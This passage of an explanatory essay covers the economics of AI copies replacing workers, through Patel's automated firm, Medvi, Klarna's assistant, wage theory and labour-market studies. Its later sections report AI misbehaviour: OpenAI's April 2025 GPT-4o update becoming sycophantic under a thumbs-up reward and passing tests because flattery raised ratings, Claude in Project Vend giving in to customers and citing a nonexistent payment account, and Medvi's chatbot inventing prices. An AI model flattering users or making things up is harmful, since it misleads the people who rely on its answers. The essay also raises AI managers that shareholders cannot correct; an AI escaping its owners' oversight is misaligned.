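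Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 finding and training each claims clerk, so 100 clerks cost $2 million before they start. Preparing a model for the same job might cost $500,000, however many copies the insurer runs. But checking a million claims a year at $2 each would cost another $2 million annually, whether clerks or copies do the work, unless the copies need less checking.

### Patel's automated firm

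In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company where AI does every job, including management. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. He developed the idea with Erdil and Besiroglu, who also argued that doubling an AI developer's chips could more than double its output.

In Patel's example, Google could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineers, with their judgement and unwritten knowledge, instead of competing to hire a few outstanding people. Google could spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to train them far more thoroughly than any person, with a doctorate in every relevant field and a detailed knowledge of all its systems. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

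Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself. In Patel's firm, copies of an AI chief executive would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. In Williamson's terms, almost nothing would be lost between levels of management. A central model would learn from everything the copies see, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights, then produce new specialised copies. A lesson from one sales call could reach every salesperson in the company, whereas people pass lessons on slowly and imperfectly.

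The same process could spread good practice between businesses. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and people can't be copied. An automated firm could staff a new business with exact copies of the AI workers that made the old one successful.

Patel presented the essay as casual speculation and was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work. He writes that one more copy of a top engineer "costs pennies". Copying the file does cost that little, but running the copy to do the engineer's work costs more. Elsewhere he accepts that computing power would be the limit, and suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running the central model alone. At the median price of late 2026, that would rent about 2.1 million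 of the newest chips all year, and those chips couldn't run engineers at the same time.

The central model is also far from current practice. Models generally keep the same weights while they work, so what one copy learns reaches the others only through written notes or further training.

Patel's most doubtful claim is that the firm would have no principal-agent problem among its workers. Copies with the same weights tend to behave alike, but they may all behave in a way the owners don't want. *The Headless Firm* predicts that companies will keep paying to monitor their AI agents for this reason. Patel himself foresees a worse conflict at the top, between an AI management that knows everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

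Shareholders can have little control even over human managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. If an AI managed a firm with this structure, outside investors would have few ways to correct it.

### Why the work might leave the firm instead

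*The Headless Firm* also starts from Coase but predicts that many firms will shrink. If AI agents can find suppliers, agree terms and check deliveries cheaply, a company can buy work that it used to do itself. In the paper's model, a customer enters a request through a single interface. A thin layer of shared technical standards passes the request to competing specialist agents and checks what they return. The firm is "headless" because the part the customer sees is separate from the part that does the work.

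Shared standards matter because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of suppliers. Connecting 100 suppliers directly to one another would mean maintaining 4,950 connections. With a common standard, each supplier needs only one, for a total of 100. This advantage disappears when the suppliers' results have to agree. Ten agents altering the same accounts form 45 pairs whose changes could conflict, so the paper predicts that bank ledgers and safety-critical controls will be hard to split up.

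AI also lowers the cost of directing work inside the firm, which on its own would favour larger firms. But the paper argues that outside specialists have the advantage where knowledge changes quickly. Suppose keeping up with changes in employment law costs $1 million a year. A company that does this itself pays the whole amount, while a specialist with 200 clients needs only $5,000 from each to cover it. The paper therefore predicts smaller firms in law, medicine and software, and larger ones in logistics, manufacturing and other fields where methods change slowly.

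Liability keeps a cost on each task in either kind of firm. *The Headless Firm* writes the cost of one more task as

cost of a task = computing + p × r

where p is the probability of an error and r is what the error costs. If an agent drafts contracts, gets one in 1,000 badly wrong and each such error costs $50,000, the expected liability is $50 a contract. With computing at $1 a contract, halving its price saves 50 cents, and halving the error rate saves $25.

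The paper overstates the point when it calls this a permanent floor under the cost of AI work. If the agent made one such error in a million contracts, the expected liability would be five cents per contract. People also make mistakes, so liability favours human workers only where their mistakes are rarer or cost less. But the formula does explain why a customer might pay a company to take legal responsibility for an agent's work. *The Headless Firm* predicts that many mid-sized firms will survive by selling this service, with far fewer staff than they needed to do the work.

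The theory is untested, and both of its authors founded a company that builds software for this market. They assume, rather than show, that companies will be able to reuse their checks from one task to the next. If they can't, the cost of checking could cancel the savings from buying work outside.

### What would make firms larger or smaller

If copies learn mainly from a company's own records, customers and mistakes, large companies have an advantage because they have more for copies to learn from and can keep it secret. Patel expects such knowledge to become the core of a firm's value, since every competitor could run equally talented staff. But if a general model that anyone can rent is good enough, a small firm has staff as capable as a large one's.

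Large firms would also need copies that reliably do what the owners want, because a mistake by the central model would affect the whole company. Small firms would need results that a customer can check without understanding how the supplier produced them, and computing prices not much higher than those large firms pay.

Patel doesn't think a single firm would take over the whole economy. A company that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and market profits and losses show when this has happened. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, the largest ones win because they have the most data on good management, until regulators break them up, which harms efficiency less than it did when people ran companies. This is plausible because each part could keep a copy of the entire staff, but the story isn't evidence that it would happen.

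A firm can also be small in staff and large in sales, and the clearest examples so far are of this kind.

### Anthropic's revenue per employee

Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million within a year, according to Lorica. The company can serve a new customer by running more copies of Claude, without hiring anybody, so its revenue has grown much faster than its workforce.

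Revenue per employee shows how well copies sell, but not how many employees they replace inside the company. Epoch AI warns that the figure depends heavily on the industry, and puts it at $5.1 million for Nvidia. Nvidia reaches that level by designing chips and paying other companies to manufacture them. Software companies could also serve many people with a small staff long before AI agents existed. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014.

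Revenue per employee also doesn't account for what a company spends on anything other than staff. Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If the same share applies, $6.6 million of revenue per employee leaves about $3 million after computing costs. That is still very high, but Anthropic spends on chips part of what another company would pay in wages.

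### Medvi's two employees

Sam Altman predicted in 2024 that AI would make a one-person company worth $1 billion possible. Two years later, the press described Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, as very nearly such a company. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, launched it in September 2024 after spending $20,000 on software and the first month's marketing. He used AI to write its code, produce its advertisements and answer its customers.

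Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025 and a net profit of $65 million, according to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. The Times had access to Medvi's finances to verify its revenue and profits. In April 2026 Medvi was on course for sales of $1.8 billion that year, and its only employees were Gallagher and his brother. Medvi's 2025 sales come to about $200 million per employee, compared with just under $1 million at Hims & Hers, an older competitor that had 2,442 employees and sales of $2.4 billion.

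That comparison mostly reflects whom each company has on its payroll. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provide Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi also pays contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and advertising agencies. It kept 16 cents of each dollar as profit, and most of the rest went to fees for the two platforms and to marketing. A fair count of the people behind Medvi's sales would include everyone at these suppliers who works on its orders.

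Medvi moved some work from AI to people as it grew. Its chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and offered hair-loss drugs that Medvi didn't sell. When customers asked for a person, the chatbot put them through to Gallagher's phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before the two platforms took over. He also replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm.

Later reporting makes Medvi look like a much worse model for other companies. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter six weeks before the profile appeared. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA doesn't approve. The FDA objected to claims that made them sound approved. Medvi replied that it had never received a letter and that the website belonged to a marketing affiliate, but the letter is addressed to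 Medvi and cites a Medvi email address. Moon, Alkire and Close report that more than two dozen other telehealth companies also received warnings, so the problem wasn't unique to a company built with AI.

AI did help with the more dubious marketing. Buntz found more than 5,000 active Facebook advertisements for Medvi, many from doctors who seem not to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". The same scripts appeared under several invented names. Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising, and that the company works to remove advertisements that show AI doctors without labeling them as AI. After Business Insider asked about the advertisements, the number fell to about 2,800.

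Medvi's legal risk illustrates the liability term in *The Headless Firm*. In March 2026 a plaintiff in California accused the company of benefiting from illegal marketing emails and sought $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. At one email per person, the claim would total at least $100 million, more than Medvi's profit for 2025. The accusation may fail in court, but each additional email costs almost nothing to send and could add $1,000 in damages.

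AI let Gallagher enter the market quickly, but Medvi also owed much of its growth to good timing. Americans already wanted cheap weight-loss drugs, and pharmacies could legally make their own versions while the brand-name drugs were scarce. The FDA declared the last of the main shortages over in February 2025, and Medvi has since depended on a narrower exception.

Medvi fits *The Headless Firm* much better than it fits Patel's proposal. Gallagher built the part that customers see and bought the rest from specialists who serve many companies, rather than copying an excellent doctor or manager. A customer suing OpenLoop alleges that at least a dozen nearly identical online shops use the same services. If so, anyone with similar marketing skills can start another, which would make Medvi's high profit hard to sustain.

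### An AI in charge of a shop

Gallagher still made the decisions at Medvi. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs went further in 2025 with Project Vend, which had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

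Newer models did better later that year, when Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. But like the first agent, it was a Claude model and tended to give in when customers asked for favours. Managers copied from the same model as the workers may be poor at catching the workers' mistakes, which would be a problem for Patel's plan to replace 30,000 managers with copies.

Project Vend is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because they are far more capable than the one that ran the shop and because its customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. Most of Claude's errors were failures of judgement that an experienced shop manager would have avoided, and better models may stop making them.

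### How many companies can afford to train a model

Even if small firms multiply, they may all depend on a few model makers. A developer breaks even when its margin on each hour of work, P – m, times the hours it sells covers its training cost, F. If n equal developers share a market of M hours, each sells M/n hours. The largest number that can break even is therefore

n = (P – m) × M / F

The invented model from the first section costs $1 billion to train and earns $1 an hour after running costs. If customers want five billion hours over the life of a model, five developers can recover their training costs. If competition lowers the margin to 50 cents an hour, only two can. If the margin stays at $1 but training costs $5 billion, only one can.

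Rising training costs don't have to reduce the number of developers, because the market may grow just as fast. With 25 billion hours of demand, five developers could each afford a $5 billion model. But a larger market also gives each developer a reason to spend more on training to take customers from the others. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't use its models to build better ones.

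Zeytoon-Nejad points out that developers with many customers have another advantage, because the use of a model produces data that can improve the next one. *The Headless Firm* accepts that model makers may become highly concentrated while the companies using their models become smaller. It warns that the model makers could then raise their prices and take most of what the small firms gain from AI.

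Several things work against this. Open-weight models let other companies sell AI work without paying for training, and distillation makes it cheaper to train a competitor. Customers also switch quickly when a better model appears, so a newcomer gets another chance every few months, though it has to pay for a new model each time. Lorica adds that tools for customising models are getting simpler, which gives more companies an alternative to the leading models for at least part of their work.

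Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell many developers' models through their cloud marketplaces, which makes it easier for customers to switch between them. But 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those marketplaces, which gives the three companies power over the developers. Google also competes with Anthropic.

Competition is strongest for abilities that are no longer new. In late 2026, a company that needed only DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash could choose from dozens of sellers, while one that needed the best available model had to buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

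## Klarna's assistant and the effect on jobs and wages

A company can replace workers with copies of a model that another company trained. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, pays to use OpenAI's models to answer its customers. It has published figures on this since 2024, so outsiders can compare its early claims with its later accounts.

### The work of 700 agents

On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that its customer service assistant, after a month in use, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all Klarna's customer service chats. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished their chats in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

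The 700 agents worked for outside companies that Klarna pays to provide customer service. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna normally needed 3,000 of these agents and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was a forecast of how much less Klarna would pay these companies than it had budgeted. In explaining this figure, Siemiatkowski didn't mention deducting the cost of the assistant.

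The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. One likely reason is that it took the easiest questions. If they each worked 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Some of the 3,000 agents may also have spent their time on phone calls and emails, which aren't counted as chats.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024) describes an outside test from the same week. The assistant found the relevant parts of Klarna's documentation, added details of the customer's order and passed more complicated questions to a person. In 15 minutes, the tester couldn't get it to make anything up. Companies had automated answers to simple questions long before this. Around 2008, Citibank automated 95% of its telephone support requests and closed a call centre with 7,000 workers, while still connecting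 its most valuable customers directly to a person.

If human agents get the harder questions, equal satisfaction scores don't show that the assistant is as good as they are. To find out, Klarna would have had to randomly assign similar questions to the assistant or to human agents and compare the results. The figures it announced don't come from such a test.

They also don't show what happened to the agents. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski later said nobody had lost a job, because the outsourcing companies moved the agents to other clients. Klarna's suppliers employed about 200,000 people, so they could probably find other work for 700 of them. They couldn't do that if most of their other clients also automated, as Siemiatkowski warned in 2024.

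### Hiring people again

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He promised that customers would always be able to talk to a person.

The change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna began with two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours, like Uber drivers. It hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents, so the plan was largely to swap one group of human workers for another. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna still wasn't replacing other employees who left.

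By late 2025 Klarna put the assistant's work at 853 agents and its savings at $60 million. Yet its spending on customer service and operations was rising, as CX Dive and Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) show:

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $42 million | about $717 million | 5.9% |
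| April–June 2025 | $51 million | $823 million | 6.2% |
| July–September 2025 | $50 million | $903 million | 5.5% |
| April–June 2026 | $58 million | $1,042 million | 5.6% |

Klarna may have saved money even though it spent more, because its business was growing. In the third quarter of 2025 it had 32% more active users than a year earlier and spent 19% more on customer service and operations, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The accounts don't show how much of that fall came from AI. The latest figure for spending as a share of revenue is also slightly low, because revenue included a $69 million gain from selling customers' debts. Without that gain, the share would have been 6.0%.

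Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction hadn't dropped. Both could be right if most questions are simple, because average satisfaction can stay high even when the few customers with difficult problems get poor service.

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described a division of labour much like Citibank's, in which the assistant answers easy questions cheaply and human help becomes a "VIP experience". Klarna recruits some of the human agents from among its own customers.

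The number of Klarna's own employees has fallen much further. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports a drop from more than 7,000 people in 2022 to fewer than 3,000, though Computer Weekly gives a starting figure of about 5,500. Klarna laid off around 800 people in 2022, before it had the assistant, and Siemiatkowski says AI had nothing to do with those layoffs. Since then, Klarna has shrunk mainly by not replacing the roughly 20% of employees who leave each year.

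Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. If Klarna replaced nobody who left, it would reach that number in about two years, so his forecast implies that it will keep hiring for some jobs. He thinks people will still have to look after large retailers such as Nike, because that business depends on personal relationships.

### Why the price of a copy limits pay

If a copy can do a job as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person much more than the copy costs. The person then has to accept lower pay or find other work. If competition keeps the price of copies close to their running cost, pay for the job can't stay far above that cost in the long run.

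By the earlier estimate, GPT-5 uses 0.8 million to 8 million tokens for a day of a software engineer's work, which costs $8 to $80 at $10 per million. At the hourly pay Epoch AI assumes, an engineer costs $400 to $800 a day. If the calculation held for the whole job, an engineer's pay would have to fall by at least 80% to match GPT-5's cost.

The calculation depends on three conditions. The copy has to do equally good work, somebody has to be able to supervise it cheaply, and there must be enough compute for every employer that wants a copy. The first two conditions change the formula:

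highest daily pay = price of a copy + its extra supervision + its extra mistakes

Klarna's 2024 figures of $40 million saved on the work of 700 agents come to about $57,000 per agent, or $230 for each of 250 working days. Suppose a copy that does the same work costs $30 a day to run. Klarna should still prefer the human agent if supervising the copy and dealing with its extra mistakes cost more than $200 a day. These costs are probably well below $200 for questions about a payment date, but could exceed it for disputed purchases or suspected fraud.

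In *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the economist Ben Shiller's argument that slightly worse work doesn't matter when AI is so much cheaper. Klarna's experience suggests that this depends on how customers react. A shopper who gets a poor answer may stop using Klarna, which could cost the company far more than it saved on the chat.

The third condition didn't hold in 2025. Epoch AI points out that the world's workforce was about a hundred times larger than the 7 million digital workers OpenAI could run. If every employer had tried to replace its staff with copies, the shortage would have pushed the price of tokens far above $10 per million. That price would then have limited pay, rather than the running cost.

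Even when all three conditions hold, the limit applies to the job, not the person doing it. Someone who can earn more elsewhere will leave, as some theatre musicians did after sound films arrived. If a minimum wage or a union agreement prevents pay from falling, employers will cut jobs instead.

### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. His argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that a task is best given to whoever gives up the least to do it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

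Suppose a chip can spend an hour either answering 20 customer emails or doing $100 worth of drug research. A person can answer five emails an hour and can't do the research. Using the chip for emails means giving up $100 of research an hour, or $5 per email. A person who answers five emails therefore frees $25 worth of chip time, so an employer can afford to pay them up to $25 an hour, even though the chip is four times as fast.

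Now suppose there are so many chips that all the valuable research gets done, and one more chip hour is worth only $4. Each email then costs 20 cents of chip time, and the person's work is worth $1 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering emails, but can't live on the pay. Matthew Barnett made this objection in an essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), arguing that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough pay to live on.

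The two sides differ mainly over how long compute will stay scarce. In the example, more chips lower pay only because the extra chips do less valuable work. If new uses for compute appeared as fast as new chips, an hour of chip time could still be worth $100 and the person could still earn $25.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) examines the long-run effects if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, becomes possible. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential for continued growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. As compute expands, machines take over all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work, such as performing or hospitality, perhaps because using compute for it isn't worthwhile. Their pay approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them, the same limit as in the email example.

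*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, ranks tasks by complexity and models what happens to wages as machines gradually become able to do harder ones. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into a smaller range of tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by increasing output and making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks for people to do and automation is slow enough. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they can fall before then if automation gets too far ahead of investment.

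In one of the paper's scenarios, AI can do everything people can within 20 years, and in another within five. In the faster scenario, the economy has less time to build the machines that would keep the remaining workers' pay high.

These theories agree more than they seem to. While some tasks still require people, cheap copies can raise the pay of anyone who can do those tasks. Once copies can do every task, scarce compute can still support wages for a time. A copy's running cost limits wages only when copies can do every task and compute is plentiful.

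### What payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for AI's effects on jobs in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, whose records cover millions of workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment in the highest- and lowest-ranked ones within each age group.

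One study estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. A revised version in November 2025 put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show this decline. By July 2025, employment of young software developers was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak. The effect appeared in the number of jobs rather than in pay, and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or improve their work.

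Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so the result can't be explained by some firms doing badly overall. The decline also remained when they left out technology companies. But their method can't rule out some other change that hit junior office jobs at many firms at once. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut back on graduates first. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised their work around AI.

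Other studies find little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours hardly differed from those of other workers. The study ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on either. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) tracked the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce and found no clear disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

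These results don't necessarily conflict. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% fall among them barely changes a national total. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it would miss graduates whom nobody hired. Klarna's case suggests why that matters, since a company that stops replacing employees who leave can shrink by half with few dismissals.

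Evidence from early 2026 also points to slower hiring rather than mass unemployment. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, though the result was barely statistically significant. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut their workforces by 0.7% over the next three years.

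All of this research covers models weaker than those of late 2026, which can often finish a day or more of software work on their own. It is better evidence about how quickly firms react to AI than about how many jobs the newest models could replace.

### Why automating part of a job can be cheaper

Firms may also stop short of replacing people because near-perfect accuracy costs much more than good accuracy. In the cost model of Li and colleagues, a firm stops improving its AI when further accuracy would cost more than it saves in wages. The cheapest choice is often to have AI do most of a task and pay people to finish it.

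Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on staff who check invoices. It can automate 80% of the work for $100,000 a year, 95% for $300,000 or all of it for $2 million. The table adds the remaining wages and shows what happens if several identical firms share the cost of the AI.

| Share of the work automated | Cost to a firm on its own | Cost per firm if 20 share | Cost per firm if 100 share |
|---|---|---|---|
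| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | $300,000 | $205,000 | $201,000 |
| 95% | $350,000 | $65,000 | $53,000 |
| All | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

A firm on its own should stop at 80% automation. The cheapest level rises to 95% when 20 firms share the system, and to full automation when 100 share it. (The table leaves out running costs, which sharing wouldn't reduce.) Partial automation can therefore last for decades in work that differs from firm to firm, but it may be temporary in work that thousands of firms do the same way.

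Li and colleagues find a similar pattern for computer vision. Most of the savings available to individual firms come from partial automation. When many firms share one system, those that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. Firms keep more people on tasks with many steps or complicated choices, which are harder to automate.

The paper uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much human time AI saves. A worker who has to sort a photograph into one of 16 equally likely categories faces four bits of uncertainty, equivalent to four yes-or-no questions. If AI narrows the choice to two categories, the worker still makes the final decision but has only one question left to answer, which takes roughly a quarter of the time.

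The effect on the remaining workers' pay depends on which part of the job AI takes over. Li and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that removing the easy parts of a job raises the expertise it requires, so pay rises but fewer people qualify, while removing the expert parts opens the job to more people and lowers pay. Klarna's assistant took over easy questions, so the remaining human agents need more skill than before, and Klarna may have to pay them more.

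Partial automation can create jobs within a firm. A study by Hampole and others found that firms needed fewer workers when AI could do more of the workers' tasks on average. But when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few tasks, demand for labour could increase as workers shifted to their other tasks.

### Who receives the income

When a copy replaces a worker, the money that used to pay the worker goes to someone else. Take the agent who costs $230 a day and the copy that costs $30 to run, and suppose that the copy needs no extra supervision. The $200 difference goes to whoever has something that the others can't easily get elsewhere:

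| Situation | Daily price of a copy | Who gets most of the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one developer has a good enough model | Just under $230 | The developer |
| Many companies sell the model, but chips are scarce | Up to $230 | Owners of chips |
| Many companies sell the model, and chips are plentiful | About $30 | Employers at first, then their customers |

In the last case, an employer keeps the $200 only until its competitors also switch to copies and cut their prices. Workers then gain as customers, but someone who has lost $230 a day will seldom save that much from lower prices.

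At Klarna, some of the money seems to have gone to the employees who stayed. Munis reports that their pay rose by nearly 50%, which Siemiatkowski attributes to higher profits. It is less clear that shareholders have gained. By February 2026, the shares had lost about 59% of their value since Klarna's initial public offering in September 2025. Klarna's operating result improved by $73 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but $69 million of that came from the gain on selling customers' debts.

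In Restrepo's model, if machines could do all work, wages would make up a shrinking share of income even if pay never fell. For example, if each unit of work earns the same amount whether a person or a computer does it, and people and computers each do 100 units, people earn half of all income. If computers do 9,900 units while people still do 100, people's share drops to 1%. Each person earns as much as before, but almost all of the growth goes to the owners of compute.

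The economist Alex Imas told Lichtenberg that technology executives think about supply and forget demand, and that people without wages can't buy what the machines make. But the income would instead go to the owners of chips, models and land, who could spend it on themselves or invest it in more chips. An economy could keep growing this way while most people had little to spend.

Most people's incomes would then depend on what they owned or what governments paid them. Pension funds already give many workers a small stake in companies that make chips and models, but low-paid people usually own few shares or none. Governments could tax the owners of compute and distribute the proceeds, or buy shares on the public's behalf. Many governments would need new revenue anyway, because they now raise much of their money by taxing wages.

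## One fault in every copy: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Klarna answers most of its customers' chats with one model, so a fault in that model could affect all of those chats at once. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a faulty update to GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people within two days.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering them, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

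By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even at half of June's rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, users would have sent almost four billion messages in the three days before the first fix, though some went to other models or to the old version.

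OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the answers instead of improving the answers.

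OpenAI tested the update, and the automated results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The group liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It decided to go with the users' ratings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

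A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result, because the fault was flattery, and flattery raises the ratings that OpenAI was relying on to find faults.

### Why the errors of copies don't average out

Suppose 1,000 workers answer the same questions and each gets 1% wrong. In the first case their errors are independent, and in the second they all make the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
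|---|---|---|
| Average number of workers wrong on a question | 10 | 10 |
| Typical result | 4 to 16 wrong | Nobody wrong on 99 questions, all 1,000 wrong on the hundredth |
| Error rate if three workers vote | 0.03% | 1% |

A company whose workers make mistakes independently always has a few to correct, and it can find most of them by asking another worker. If the workers are identical, they all answer 99 questions correctly, and then all 1,000 get the hundredth wrong. Asking another worker doesn't reveal that mistake, because they all give the same answer.

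Real workers fall somewhere between the two columns. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for the variance of the share of N workers who are right, which is also the variance of the share who are wrong:

variance = p(1 – p)/N × (1 + (N – 1)ρ)

Here p is the chance that a worker is right, and ρ is the correlation between two workers' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Dividing N by the last bracket gives the number of independent workers whose average result would vary as much as the group's. If ρ is just 0.01, the average result of 1,000 workers varies as much as that of 91 independent workers.

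Copies of a model have a much higher correlation than that, though it is below 1 because a model chooses its words partly at random. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At those values, 1,000 copies of one model are equivalent to 1.25 independent workers, and 1,000 different models to 2.4. Part of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone, which is true of people too, but people don't all start flattering their customers at once, as the copies of GPT-4o did after the update.

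### A faulty file on 8.5 million computers

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a far more expensive failure of the same kind, though no language model was involved. Its software runs on other companies' computers and regularly receives files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a file that made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

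CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's tests missed this. The tests had always let the 21st field match anything, so the software never tried to read it. The program that checked new files also relied on the false assumption that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike was more confident in this file because four earlier files of the same type had worked since March.

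CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had affected 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be online again.

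Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It attributes $1.9 billion of the total to healthcare companies and about $860 million to six airlines. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and made the estimate within five days, so the figure is rough. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 American hospitals. CrowdStrike did this much damage with only about 15% of the security software market, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

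Shared faults are also hard to insure. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance each year of an unrelated $1 million loss, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than twice that. If the clients all depend on the same software, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $1 billion in a day. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses, partly because policies had low limits. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reported that United was still suing one insurer for $5 million two years later.

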